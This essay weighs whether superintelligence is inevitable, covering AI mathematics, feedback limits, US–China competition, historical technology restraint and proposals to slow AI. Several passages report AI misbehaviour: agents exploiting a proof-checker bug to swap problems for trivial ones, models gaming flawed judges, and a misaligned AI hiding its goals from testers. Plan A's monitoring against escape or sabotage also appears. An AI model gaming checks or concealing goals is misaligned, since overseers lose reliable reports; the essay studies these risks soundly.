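AI's mathematical results in 2026 test the idea that AI can't go beyond existing human knowledge. The DeepMind report mentions several besides the Navier–Stokes proof, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. OpenAI's models also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in the proof-checking language Lean.

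These proofs were not in any training text, so they refute the strong version of the ceiling argument, that AI can only repeat or summarize what people have already worked out. They also count against a weaker version, that AI can recombine known ideas but only in ways too simple to solve problems that defeated experts.

They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people had already stated the problems and defined the terms, and a proof can be new while using only familiar concepts. An AI that introduced a concept mathematicians then found useful for other problems would be better evidence.

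Mathematics also has unusually reliable feedback. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that AI systems use to improve, from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A proof checker | Works only for claims that someone can state formally |
| Results of running code | Software tests | A faulty program can pass |
| A trained judge | Another AI model grades the answer | The judge makes mistakes that the AI can exploit |
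| The AI's own assessment | Its confidence in an answer | Can reinforce confident mistakes |

Across the literature, they find that AI has improved itself most where the feedback is most reliable. This is an observed pattern rather than a measured law, but it is a reason to expect progress in mathematics and programming to carry over only partly to other fields.

### Fields without a proof checker

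Several experiments in the survey illustrate the problem. In one, language models criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 percent, and the models increasingly rephrased what they had already written. After a single check against an outside source in the third round, the amount of new information rose again.

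In another experiment, AI agents carried out research and wrote papers. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission to a leading AI conference. Reviews that also considered the underlying code and data showed that these ratings were too generous. In a third study, twelve leading models judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. These studies are from July 2026 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

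One autonomous system refined a language model over several weeks without human help and placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score kept rising while its external results did not, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning. This is encouraging evidence that AI can correct a misleading measure, but the system had an external score to compare with.

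Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. To keep improving a general AI, developers need frequent and reliable feedback on all kinds of tasks, including those whose answers no human can judge. Otherwise the AI may learn to exploit flaws in its tests. In one case study they describe, agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott.

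AI could help by generating new tests, or developers could reward open-ended achievements such as scientific progress. Genewein and colleagues concede that no one knows how to make generated tests cover general intelligence, and that open-ended achievements rarely provide feedback.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence across all fields. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For instance, an automated laboratory could keep raising its scores on programming and mathematics without producing an AI that gives better advice on foreign policy.

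This may be the most serious of the six bottlenecks, because extra computing power doesn't directly solve it. It could leave AI far above humans in some fields and near their level in others for a long time, which wouldn't count as superintelligence under any definition that requires breadth. But human experts also work without proof checkers, learning instead from whether patients recover, bridges stand and predictions come true. An AI could learn from the same outcomes, and many copies could share what each one learned. The bottleneck would be permanent only if some important ability couldn't be improved by any obtainable feedback.

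### Newport's case

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it is still "many, many key technical innovations away" and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks companies avoid the technical details by claiming that AI will make those innovations itself.

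Newport is right that recursive self-improvement can serve as a placeholder for discoveries that nobody has made. But he doesn't name the missing discoveries, so readers can't check whether AI is getting closer to them. One reader replied that leading models scored at most 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. Another answered that such tests check contained knowledge, not raw intelligence. Both could be partly right, because solving the test shows that models overcame one obstacle quickly but doesn't show how many remain.

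Newport also emphasizes that AI includes more than language models, such as systems that play games, study proteins and drive cars. This weakens his case against eventual superintelligence, because a limit on language models needn't apply to other kinds of AI. A reader of an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, similarly argued that if language models can't reach superintelligence, researchers will look for a paradigm that can. Another reader, who shared Newport's doubts about language models, asked him to say outright whether he thought superintelligence was fundamentally impossible, like time travel.

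That would be a different claim from the one Newport defends in September. If superintelligence is many innovations away, that is a reason to expect a long wait. It is a reason to expect that superintelligence will never arrive only if at least one of those innovations is impossible or people stop looking for it.

### Many copies at the human level

Even if these limits stopped every individual AI at about human level, enough fast copies together could still meet DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, though probably not Chalmers's. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI copies people can run could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies would become about 390 million in four years.

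The members of such a collective could also exchange information much faster than people can. An AI running a company could talk to every worker without layers of managers. But today's AI collectives gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialization is often superficial. Genewein and colleagues think the main question is whether collectives can do most kinds of research and development or only a narrow set of tasks.

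How much it helps to run more copies of an AI depends on whether the copies fail independently and whether any of them can form the concepts a problem requires. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the insight needed to solve a problem. If those chances are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a million copies succeeds, and with ten million copies success is almost certain. If the copies are so similar that they all fail together, ten million do no better than one. If the insight requires a concept that none of them can form, the chance is zero for any number of copies.

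The collective also has to recognize the right answer when one copy finds it. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out the one valid proof among ten million attempts. In a field without such a check, the correct answer might go unnoticed among millions of plausible mistakes. Large numbers of copies can therefore make up for limited individual ability most easily where answers are easy to check. Elsewhere, the collective would have to test its best candidates in the real world, and extra copies would help only to the extent that they let it run more tests or choose better ones.

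## Whether competition leaves developers and states a choice

Even if no technical limit stops AI short of superintelligence, people could still decide not to build it. Many in the industry doubt that anyone is free to make that decision. They argue that the rewards are so large that someone will build it, so a company or country that holds back affects only who builds it first.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes the remark in the newsletter Obsolete, writes that people inside AI companies usually reason that if they don't build AGI, someone less responsible will. Political leaders think about their rivals in similar terms. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Russian president Vladimir Putin said in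 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a fuller argument on the structure of world politics. No authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself, and its safety depends on its power relative to its rivals. If AI automates labor, a country's stock of advanced chips could matter as much as its population once did. Superintelligence would also speed up all later military research. It might reveal where nuclear submarines are or make missile defenses good enough to stop a counterattack. A country that alone had it might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. A government that believes this can't let a rival build superintelligence first, however much it dislikes the race. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that voluntary pauses by companies can't remove this pressure.

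### Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind and co-wrote its report on superintelligence, calls his general theory of this kind military–economic adaptationism. Some earlier scholars had written as if technology drove history by itself. Historians who studied particular inventions objected that technology merely opens a door, and that people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe answered in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

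The process Dafoe describes starts with a new technology that most groups are free to ignore. Once one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants it. Most societies act before they are defeated. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes that crash. A government can likewise imagine losing a war for lack of a weapon and buy it in advance.

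Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted about 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone, and Dafoe's interviewer added that the sea had probably given it extra time.

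The example supports the claim that one country can't give up a powerful technology forever while others keep developing it. It is weaker evidence about what happens if nobody develops the technology, because Perry already had steamships and nobody has a superintelligence. Developers and states are under pressure to build one because they expect a rival to, and that expectation could change.

Dafoe's theory also applies only to technologies that make their owners stronger. Guns and steamships did, but a superintelligence that escaped its builders' control might not. Competition usually eliminates technologies that don't, because the societies that adopt them fail while others survive. That process would not work if the first failure killed everyone.

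The pressure to compete also varies. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of the international system affects how fiercely states compete, and therefore how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of technology. States can also take a long time to fall behind. *Engines of power* finds that electricity made armies stronger in many ways but took decades to spread through them. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that superintelligence could take effect much faster, because it would accelerate the research.

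Critics have said that people who say AGI is coming take away citizens' ability to imagine any other future. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of where their efforts will last and where the system will resist them. He treats competition as something people can influence, and in the same interview he calls global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition for AI to go well.

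### When racing pays

A simple game can show when competition removes the choice and when it doesn't. Two rivals each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the side choosing.

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if building alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if building alone is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

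Suppose first that building alone is worth 4. Racing then yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Better communication doesn't help, because a side gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say that competition leaves no choice.

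If building alone is instead worth only 2, because the builder may lose control of what it builds, each side does better to hold back when its rival holds back (3 versus 2), but still does better to race when its rival races (1 versus 0). The game then has two stable outcomes, both sides racing or both holding back, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Mild pessimism is enough to reduce the value from 4 to 2. If a lone builder has a 90 percent chance of keeping control, which is worth 4, and a 10 percent chance of a disaster worth −16, the average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. Borretti would put the value lower. He argues that people would lose control of the economy that superintelligence created, and so would not get to keep the money. This is his answer to the apparent absurdity of expecting anyone to pass up superintelligence, which he compares to a trillion-dollar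 bill lying on the ground.

Such a disaster wouldn't spare the side that held back. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that if one state loses control of its AI, it endangers all the others. With the same numbers, holding back while the rival builds is then worth −1.6 instead of 0. Whether it makes sense to join the race anyway depends on how much a second project adds to the danger:

- If the risk stays at 10 percent when both race, racing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 16 = −0.7, which is better than −1.6.
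- If haste raises the risk to 30 percent, racing is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 16 = −4.1, and holding back is better even against a rival that races.

The break-even risk is about 15 percent. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a sufficient reason to race only if joining in adds little to the danger, or if the advantage over the rival is worth the added risk.

### Trust and verification

Even when holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back, each side needs some confidence that the other will do so. Suppose the rival holds back with probability p. In the version of the table's game where building alone is worth 2, holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above one half.

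Promises alone don't establish this. A side that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races too, so it also has a reason to promise restraint. Both sides also have to see the danger. If one government thinks the risk of losing control is negligible, it still values building alone at 4 and will race, and the other has to expect that. Borretti argues that if Americans can understand why building superintelligence would be catastrophic, the Chinese can too. That is plausible, but each side also has to know that the other understands it.

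Verification can make up for a lack of trust if it detects violations early enough. Suppose inspectors would discover a violation soon enough for the side holding back to almost catch up, giving it a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0. The probability that its rival will also hold back would then need to be only one sixth, rather than one half, for restraint to be worthwhile. Discovering the violation after the rival had a superintelligence would help very little.

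The number of rivals also matters. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with two rivals, 53 percent with six and 35 percent with ten. Restraint is therefore much more realistic while only a few organizations can build the most advanced AI.

### How few can build it now

Borretti replies to the competition argument by asking how something so centralized can be inevitable. By his count, there are in practice two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. So few people can do the work that they keep moving between the same employers. Only the United States and China are in the race, and no one working alone is about to build a superintelligence on a laptop.

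An agreement would probably need to include more than two developers. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record. But all three companies are American, so a single government could set rules for them.

The gap between the two countries is large by some measures. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which Huawei chips were probably inside. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site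 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the world record kept doubling every seven months, the site would fall from 7 percent of the record to under 3 percent by then. Chips are the main difficulty. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as China can supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of that of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

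Comparing single sites can exaggerate the difference between China and the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's total data center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of the United States' 56. These figures include data centers that do no AI work, and power capacity is a poor measure of chip quality. But electricity could become more important if chips stop being the main shortage. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's rapid expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap.

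The two countries' models are much closer than their data centers. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes the American lead as growing to nine months, up from three to six, as the United States closes off three things Chinese companies have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they used to train their own.

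Followers who learn from a leader can stay close to it with far less computing power. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would have no outputs from stronger models to learn from, and might need much longer than nine months to make the next advance. The lag during a race is therefore a poor guide to how fast the follower would move alone.

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as recent examples. A later agreement can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, so someone who wanted to defy it could start from a model a few months behind the frontier instead of from nothing. They would still need computing power to develop it further.

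Falling costs also make concentration harder to sustain, because more groups can afford advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year once better algorithms are included. At a fourfold yearly fall, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Dafoe thinks cheap computing also limits how long a discovery can be delayed, because somebody will probably stumble on the idea once any doctoral student can run the experiments. Governments may therefore have only a limited time to use the opportunity that concentration gives them.

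### Technologies that people held back

Lovely and the writer Nate Sharpe reply that people have refused tempting technologies before. Lovely argues that technology results from deliberate choices, and that people can shape the forces behind those choices. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe lists cases of restraint and acknowledges how each differs from AI. Borretti adds that rich societies regulate even useful and harmless activities, such as building a house, so severely that many never happen.

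Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted them. None of the three has them now, yet Borretti points out that it would have been easier then to argue that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread than it is today to argue that superintelligence is inevitable. Nuclear weapons resemble AI in their military value and dependence on something scarce. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which gave the states that secured it a way to enforce rules and limit the spread of weapons.

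But this restraint began after the bomb was invented. The United States built the first bombs in a project that consumed 0.4 percent of its national output because it needed to have them before others did, which fits the competition argument well. A country like Sweden could also give up the bomb without losing anything its economy needed, but a country that renounced advanced AI might forgo a large amount of automated labor. And North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being poor and isolated. Nuclear restraint could survive that failure, but a single violation would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

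Threats are another way to hold a rival back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. In the game, this would lower the value of building alone without requiring trust. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States didn't attack, and China got the bomb, so a state can foresee a rival's breakthrough, have the means to act and still decide against it.

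Rival superpowers have agreed to limits before. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but testing moved underground and the arms race continued. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, despite the obvious strategic advantage of having them there. Sharpe points out that this agreement was relatively easy to verify because nuclear-armed satellites are easy to detect. Limits on AI would be harder to verify. Cottier and Bye could find a large data center and estimate its size from space, and inspectors would have less to go on if AI were developed in small laboratories. But the top of their estimated range is almost four times the bottom, and satellite images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

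Biological weapons resemble AI more closely in this respect. The same laboratories and skills can serve medicine or war, as the same chips can serve ordinary or dangerous AI. The United States ended its own offensive program without waiting for an agreement, and a global ban took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union nevertheless ran a huge secret weapons program, Biopreparat, which is a bad sign for any AI agreement that relies on promises. But nobody stood to make money from biological weapons, and armies had more effective ones, so a country could give them up and lose little even if its rival cheated. A country that held back on AI would lose much more if AI's advocates are right about its value.

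Human reproductive cloning is the example in which restraint looks most complete. After Dolly the sheep, widespread revulsion led many countries to ban it, and the norm has held without a perfect global treaty. As with the hoped-for restraint on superintelligence, people object to the thing itself, whoever does it, so they don't have to settle who may have it. They also acted before anyone had succeeded. However, a country gains no military or economic advantage from a cloned baby, so it doesn't fall behind others by refusing. A clone would also take decades to grow up, while an AI company can see within months whether a new model is better. Cloning is therefore good evidence that a shared moral judgment can hold back a technology when there is little incentive to develop it, but it can't show whether such a judgment would withstand a strong military and commercial incentive.

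In the 1970s, when it became possible to combine DNA from different organisms, biologists chose to pause certain experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines. Their field was small enough for its members to coordinate directly, and the field of frontier AI may still be small enough too. The biologists resumed the experiments afterwards, so Asilomar is an example of making research safer rather than giving it up.

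These cases provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Four of Sharpe's five examples date from 1963 to 1975, a period Sharpe acknowledges may have been unusually favorable for agreements. None of the cases combined a large commercial reward, a decisive military advantage and easy concealment, and AI may combine all three.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Whether racing is always the better choice for the US and Chinese governments depends partly on how they see the danger. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to the channel in September 2026. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In their statements, the term therefore covers AI in general and doesn't imply that either leader meant AI far beyond human ability.

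Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

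According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding between the leaders the next day, that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The understanding restricts only how armies use AI, so both countries could honor it fully and still build a superintelligence.

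Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in rented data centers abroad. These restrictions help keep frontier AI concentrated for now. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply of chips, and Bessent attributed China's small orders for Nvidia's H200 chip to that effort. If China succeeds, the United States will lose some of its ability to limit what China can build.

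Restrictions of this kind also make trust harder. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Thorbecke thinks the talks should have a more modest goal than trust, which is for each side to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding. By December, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Thorbecke saw it becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

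University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) is more pessimistic about restraint but argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Safety work would be worthwhile whatever China did, so it does not depend on trust. It would make the race less dangerous but would not give either side a reason to leave it.

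The November statements suggest that both governments recognize some danger, which mutual restraint requires. But they don't show that either would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it first. Trump's warning about regulation and Bessent's emphasis on the lead are evidence that the American government, at least, still values being ahead very highly.

AI executives often cite China as the reason they have no choice, but Thorbecke observes that the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT has come from other companies. Most of those rivals are subject to American law. Companies that can't trust one another to slow down could still do so if their government required them all to at once. With a lead of around nine months, the United States could require a short delay without falling behind China. During a delay of several years, however, Chinese companies could catch up unless their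 own government held them back too.

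## Whether a slowdown changes more than the date

If Washington and Beijing slowed AI development, anyone who thinks superintelligence is only a matter of time could argue that they had merely postponed it. Whether that is right depends on the kind of slowdown. A slower pace sets no limit on how capable AI can eventually become. A pause holds AI at some level until developers meet a condition, such as showing that a more capable system would be safe. A lasting prohibition forbids superintelligence, with no plan to allow it later.

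A slower pace is consistent with the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time, since it still arrives unless something else stops it. A conditional pause could either delay superintelligence or prevent it, because developers may never meet the condition for resuming. A prohibition is meant to keep superintelligence from ever arriving, although someone can support one without being sure that it would last.

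### Four proposals

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even at that pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, so it is not enough to ask whether to build it.

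Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the November plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and is delaying the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

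A compulsory wait sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. If the first of ten rounds lasts a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all ten take about two years without any waits. Nine waits of 90 days between rounds would stretch that to a little over four years, while nine waits of 14 days would add only about four months. This minimum rules out Ord's singularity but not superintelligence. Developers could also use the waiting time to make the next improvement larger.

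The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines a slower pace with a pause. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor describes a scenario in which two governments track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, move them to data centers that each side can inspect, and set a ceiling on capability that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence follows in 2040. But the contributor thinks that if trustworthy AI systems needed until 2100 to be sure of success, people should give them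 that long.

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports the researchers' view that people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it. Their Plan A is less definite, because the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, as Kokotajlo explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The researchers put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 percent.

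The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, proposes a stricter pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs above 10²² would require approval. Countries would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing models. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues believe it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they see no political will to do so.

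Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements to keep anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the bill was unclear when they announced it in September.

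*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than Chalmers or DeepMind does. It includes any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition covers AGI. The ban would also outlaw the genius-level AI that Plan A relies on for alignment research, so a supporter of slowing down could not consistently want both proposals in full.

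| Proposal | What it restricts | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve the next | 60 to 90 days per model | The wait runs out |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Capability, under a rising ceiling | To about 2040, or longer | Confidence that alignment will work |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Large training runs, chips and algorithm research | Potentially decades | The ability to build superintelligence safely |
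| Sanders and Casar's ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | Only repeal |

"Permanently" means the ban has no expiry date, but a later Congress could still repeal it. A treaty can also collapse before anyone has met its conditions. This is one reason Plan A aims for 2040 instead of waiting as long as possible. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years. In the discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant prefers Plan A to a long halt in all AI progress for the same reason, while another finds it abhorrent to hand power to AI within little more than a decade.

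Somebody also has to judge whether developers have met the condition for ending a pause. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would monitor each other's computing but lacks procedures for making decisions. If American officials thought alignment was solved and Chinese officials disagreed, the deal could end earlier or last longer than either side had planned.

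### How long a limit on computing power lasts

Limits on computing power are attractive because large clusters of chips are expensive and hard to hide. But better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less computing, so a fixed limit gradually stops working. If a dangerous system now needs M times as much computing as the limit allows, and that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the limit lasts:

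T = log M / log g

Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would take, but suppose it is 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would then be 1,000 times too low to build one. If algorithms need a third as much computing each year as the year before, as Google DeepMind estimates, the limit would prevent such a system from being built for log 1,000 / log 3, or about 6.3 years. Making the limit ten times stricter would add only 2.1 years. A single discovery that cut the requirement a hundredfold would shorten the 6.3 years by 4.2.

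Scher and colleagues therefore restrict algorithmic research too. How much time this gains depends on how far it slows progress:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | How long the limit lasts |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| 2-fold | 10 years |
| 1.5-fold | 17 years |
| 1.1-fold | 72 years |

In all these cases the limit eventually fails because the requirement keeps falling at a constant rate. If progress slows fast enough, the limit can last forever, just as a falling hazard can leave the total probability of arrival below 100 percent. Suppose the first year's improvement is threefold and each later one is 20 percent smaller on a logarithmic scale, so the second is 2.4-fold and the third is 2-fold. The total improvement never exceeds 3⁵, or 243-fold, so a limit 1,000 times below the initial requirement holds. If the improvements shrink by only 10 percent a year on the same scale,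 that limit fails after about 9.4 years.

Restrictions on research are harder to enforce than limits on large training runs, because ideas don't take up space or use electricity. But limits on training may themselves slow algorithmic research if researchers need large experiments to find better methods.

There is some evidence that they do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer reduced the computing needed about 6-fold in training runs of around 10¹⁵ operations, but 28-fold in runs of around 10¹⁷. Small experiments would have greatly understated its value at the larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a mistake that developers made until 2022 about how to train large models efficiently. It suggests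 that finding the mistake took years partly because it required a series of very expensive training runs, although the mistake may also have mattered little until models became huge.

If most progress depends on scale, the threefold rate overstates how fast efficiency would grow under an enforced limit. Tadepalli's lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, is about 9 percent a year. The same limit would last about 77 years at that rate, but less than six at the highest rate Tadepalli cites. Governments could therefore estimate much better how much time a limit would gain if they measured how algorithms improve when developers cannot run larger experiments.

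Critics of limits on computing also worry that someone might discover a radically different AI design that needs little of it. A participant in the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* answers that such discoveries have been rare and that Plan A would not increase the effort spent looking for them. Even if one is unlikely in any given year, the chance grows over a long pause, especially if researchers use capable AI to search.

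Developers can also get better answers from a model without training a larger one, by giving it more computing power when they use it. The data analysis in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that these better answers alone don't completely defeat limits on the size of training runs. Training a successor on those answers could be a greater problem, because this form of recursive self-improvement might keep each run within the limit.

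Cheaper hardware and better algorithms make violations easier to hide. MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could match that result in under three months. So governments would have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored chips, and would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers.

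For now, inspectors have the advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. But with training efficiency tripling each year, a run of that size could match today's frontier in 6.3 years, even if nobody connected any more computers.

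### What a delay can change

Delaying superintelligence can change how safe it is, even if it still arrives. Kokotajlo argues that alignment needs years of work, because a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to. Developers could then miss the most dangerous failures in testing. They may also have to stop several times and retrain a system with a different design. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed plausibly could in a few years.

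So where to pause matters. MIRI's agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, which avoids relying on powerful AI but leaves most of the safety work to people. Plan A would allow much more capable AI to help. To keep these systems from escaping or sabotaging the research, it would confine them to guarded data centers and have AI from other companies and countries monitor them. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent.

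Institutions can also improve during a delay. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology to monitor data centers as Plan A requires would take one or two years to get ready. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds that researchers understand progress toward automated AI research better than they understand how much it would accelerate AI. It still supports some preparation, partly because a backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers. Preparing a way to slow down doesn't commit a government to using it, so the preparation makes sense even for someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close.

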